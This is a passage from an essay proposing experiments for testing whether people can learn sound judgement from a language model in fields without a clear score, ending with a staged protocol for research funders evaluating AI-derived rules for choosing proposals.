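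Still, these were experienced researchers judging short projects in their own field, and they had no reason to favour the machine. If their ratings predict the outcome of a three-month project so poorly, we should expect ratings of a ten-year research programme to be even less predictive.

### Waiting for outcomes

Si and colleagues' experiment also gives an idea of what waiting costs. They paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so a typical project cost about $2,660 before computing and reviews. At that rate, all 43 projects would have cost about $114,000. The final measure was another set of expert ratings, which reflected the experimental results but not whether anyone later used the work.

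Outcomes can also mislead when people act on the system's advice. If a funder rejects every proposal that a model predicts will fail, nobody learns whether any of them would have succeeded. Fluri and colleagues note a similar problem with their own checks, since a forecast can change the event it predicts. Random assignment solves part of this problem. For example, a funder could choose by lottery among proposals near the cut-off, then compare the results of funded proposals that the model rated highly with the results of those it rated poorly.

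Waiting for an outcome works for political strategy only if there are many similar decisions, such as which of two messages to send to a million voters. It doesn't help with the intensive-care bed.

### Hiding a score to test the substitutes

We could find out how far to trust these substitutes by trying them in a field that has a score. In a withheld-score test, researchers hide the score from everyone who extracts, selects or teaches the ideas. Those people use only methods that would be available without a score, write down which ideas they believe and why, and teach them. The researchers then reveal the score.

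Suppose a team extracts 20 ideas and its checks approve 8. An outside group then reveals the score, and 6 of the 8 approved ideas (75 per cent) turn out to improve the learners' results, compared with 3 of the 12 rejected ones (25 per cent). The checks were informative because the approved ideas were more often good. If the two percentages had been equal, the checks would have been worthless, even if some of the ideas were excellent. Testing the rejected ideas is therefore essential, although it means spending time teaching ideas that the team thinks are bad.

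Chess seems the natural place to try this, but AlphaZero would be the wrong system because it trained on game results, which would still shape its play even if the researchers never saw them. A fairer test would use a system trained as it would be for an unscored field, such as a language model trained on amateurs' opinions about chess moves but not on who won. The people who select the ideas should also be too weak at chess to judge the moves themselves.

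In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a related experiment called sandwiching. Non-experts try to get good answers from a model whose ability lies between theirs and that of experts. They work without expert help, and experts grade the answers at the end. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version with difficult multiple-choice questions. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

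Those participants could use the model when they answered. In a withheld-score test, we take the model away before the final measurement to find out what the person has learned. We also test particular ideas to see which ones helped.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues' experiment with blog posts comes close in form to a full test, because they hid the labels during training and used them only for grading. They also copied the data into a new file without the labels to make sure none had leaked. But they graded a model's answers and did not teach people. Schut and colleagues did teach people, but used game results to choose what to teach. A full test would combine the first study's hidden labels with the second study's human pupils.

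Each hidden score can properly test a team's checks only once. If the team sees that its checks failed, adjusts them and tries again on the same data, it is using the score to design the method. The team needs to test the adjusted checks in a new field, or at least on new data that nobody on the team has seen.

### What a successful test would leave open

A method that passed tests in chess, arithmetic and weather forecasting might still fail in ethics, because fields with scores differ from fields without them in ways that affect the method. For example, a model trained on chess writing learns from people who lost games when they made mistakes, while a model trained on ethical writing mostly combines opinions.

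Canavan and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen. Several methods that looked good on ordinary maths problems followed political leaning when the subject was political. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

We can reduce the gap by choosing scored fields that share the difficulties of the unscored one. If most people share a mistaken belief about the target field, we should test the method on questions that most people get wrong. If good ideas are rare in the target field, they should be rare in the test too. Canavan and colleagues found that most methods had trouble recognising malicious computer commands after training on data in which at least 99 per cent of the commands were safe. This suggests that finding a few outstanding proposals among many may also be hard.

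Results from several such fields would be more informative than a single success. If a method's accuracy falls steadily as feedback gets slower and opinions get more partisan, we should expect it to do even worse where there is no feedback. If its accuracy does not fall, we have some reason for optimism about research judgement. It would remain doubtful whether the method works for ethics, because ethical questions may have no correct answer and no scored field has questions like that.

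### A protocol for judging research proposals

Suppose a language model often disagrees with a research funder's reviewers, and the funder wants to know whether the reviewers could learn from the model. The funder should begin with a narrow question, such as which of two three-month projects would produce the more useful result. Asking which proposal is "better" would mix usefulness with taste.

**What to extract.** The team collects pairs of proposals, removes the authors' names, and edits the proposals to the same format and roughly the same length. It runs the model several times on each pair and keeps the pairs for which the model's choice is stable and most reviewers disagree with that choice. The team then asks the model for a rule that explains its choices, along with any exceptions. If the team has access to the model's activations, it also compares those for preferred and rejected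 proposals. A candidate rule might be to prefer projects whose main experiment would be informative even if the proposed method failed.

Before teaching the rule to anyone, the team checks whether something simpler explains the model's choices. If fashionable terms or a confident tone predict those choices as well as the rule does, the team should drop the rule.

**Quick consistency checks.** Next, the team should test the AI system on new pairs of proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals or rewording them should not change the system's choice, and deleting a necessary control experiment should not make it more likely to choose a proposal. The team should decide beforehand how many failures it will accept. For example, it might stop if swapping the order reverses more than one choice in ten, because the system's choices would then be too unstable to teach to people.

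The team also asks models from other companies to apply the rule and to argue against it. Agreement among them should count for little, but a good objection may reveal an exception that the rule needs. If an objection shows that the rule can't be fixed, there is no reason to continue testing it.

The learners should be active researchers with some reviewing experience, who can understand the proposals but may not yet have fixed habits. The team randomly assigns half of them to learn the extracted rule and the other half to spend the same time learning a decoy, a plausible rule the team invented that doesn't match the model's choices. Both lessons should look equally polished. If learners find the decoy just as convincing, their enthusiasm for the extracted rule is not evidence for it.

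Everyone then predicts the model's choices on new pairs, including pairs where the rule doesn't apply. If the group with the real rule does no better than the group with the decoy, the rule is wrong or too hard to learn. The team can revise the rule once and test it on fresh pairs. If it fails again, the team should stop, because with enough revisions some rule will pass by luck.

**A rehearsal with hidden results.** Good predictions show only that the reviewers have learned the model's view. To test whether that view helps, the team needs proposals for finished projects whose results neither the reviewers nor the model has seen. The projects must have ended after the model's training data was collected, and the set should include unpublished failures. The reviewers choose one proposal from each pair, and an outside group reveals how the projects turned out only after the choices are made.

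If the group with the real rule doesn't choose better projects than the group with the decoy, the funder should stop there. If it chooses worse ones, the reason to stop is even clearer, and the result would show that the model's rule can do harm.

**New projects.** If the rule passes, the funder can test it on proposals that nobody has carried out. Forty short projects, which make only 20 pairs, would cost about $106,000 at Si and colleagues' rates of pay, not counting computing and reviews. Even if the taught reviewers picked the better project in 14 pairs, guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. The rehearsal can include many more pairs for the same money, so its result should count for more.

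A separate panel should rate the proposals blind before the work starts and the results after it ends. Nobody on the panel should have learned the rule, or they might give higher marks to projects that follow it. The panel should consist of people, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which model-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. If the rule raises the ratings of the proposals but not of the results, the funder should abandon it, because it makes proposals more appealing without making the research better.

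**Limits on use.** A rule that passes every stage could still do damage if all funders adopted it. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if each firm had chosen its quarter independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But if every funder rejected the same proposals, nobody would find out which of them would have worked. The funder should keep awarding some grants without the rule, and stop using the rule if those projects do as well as the ones it selects.
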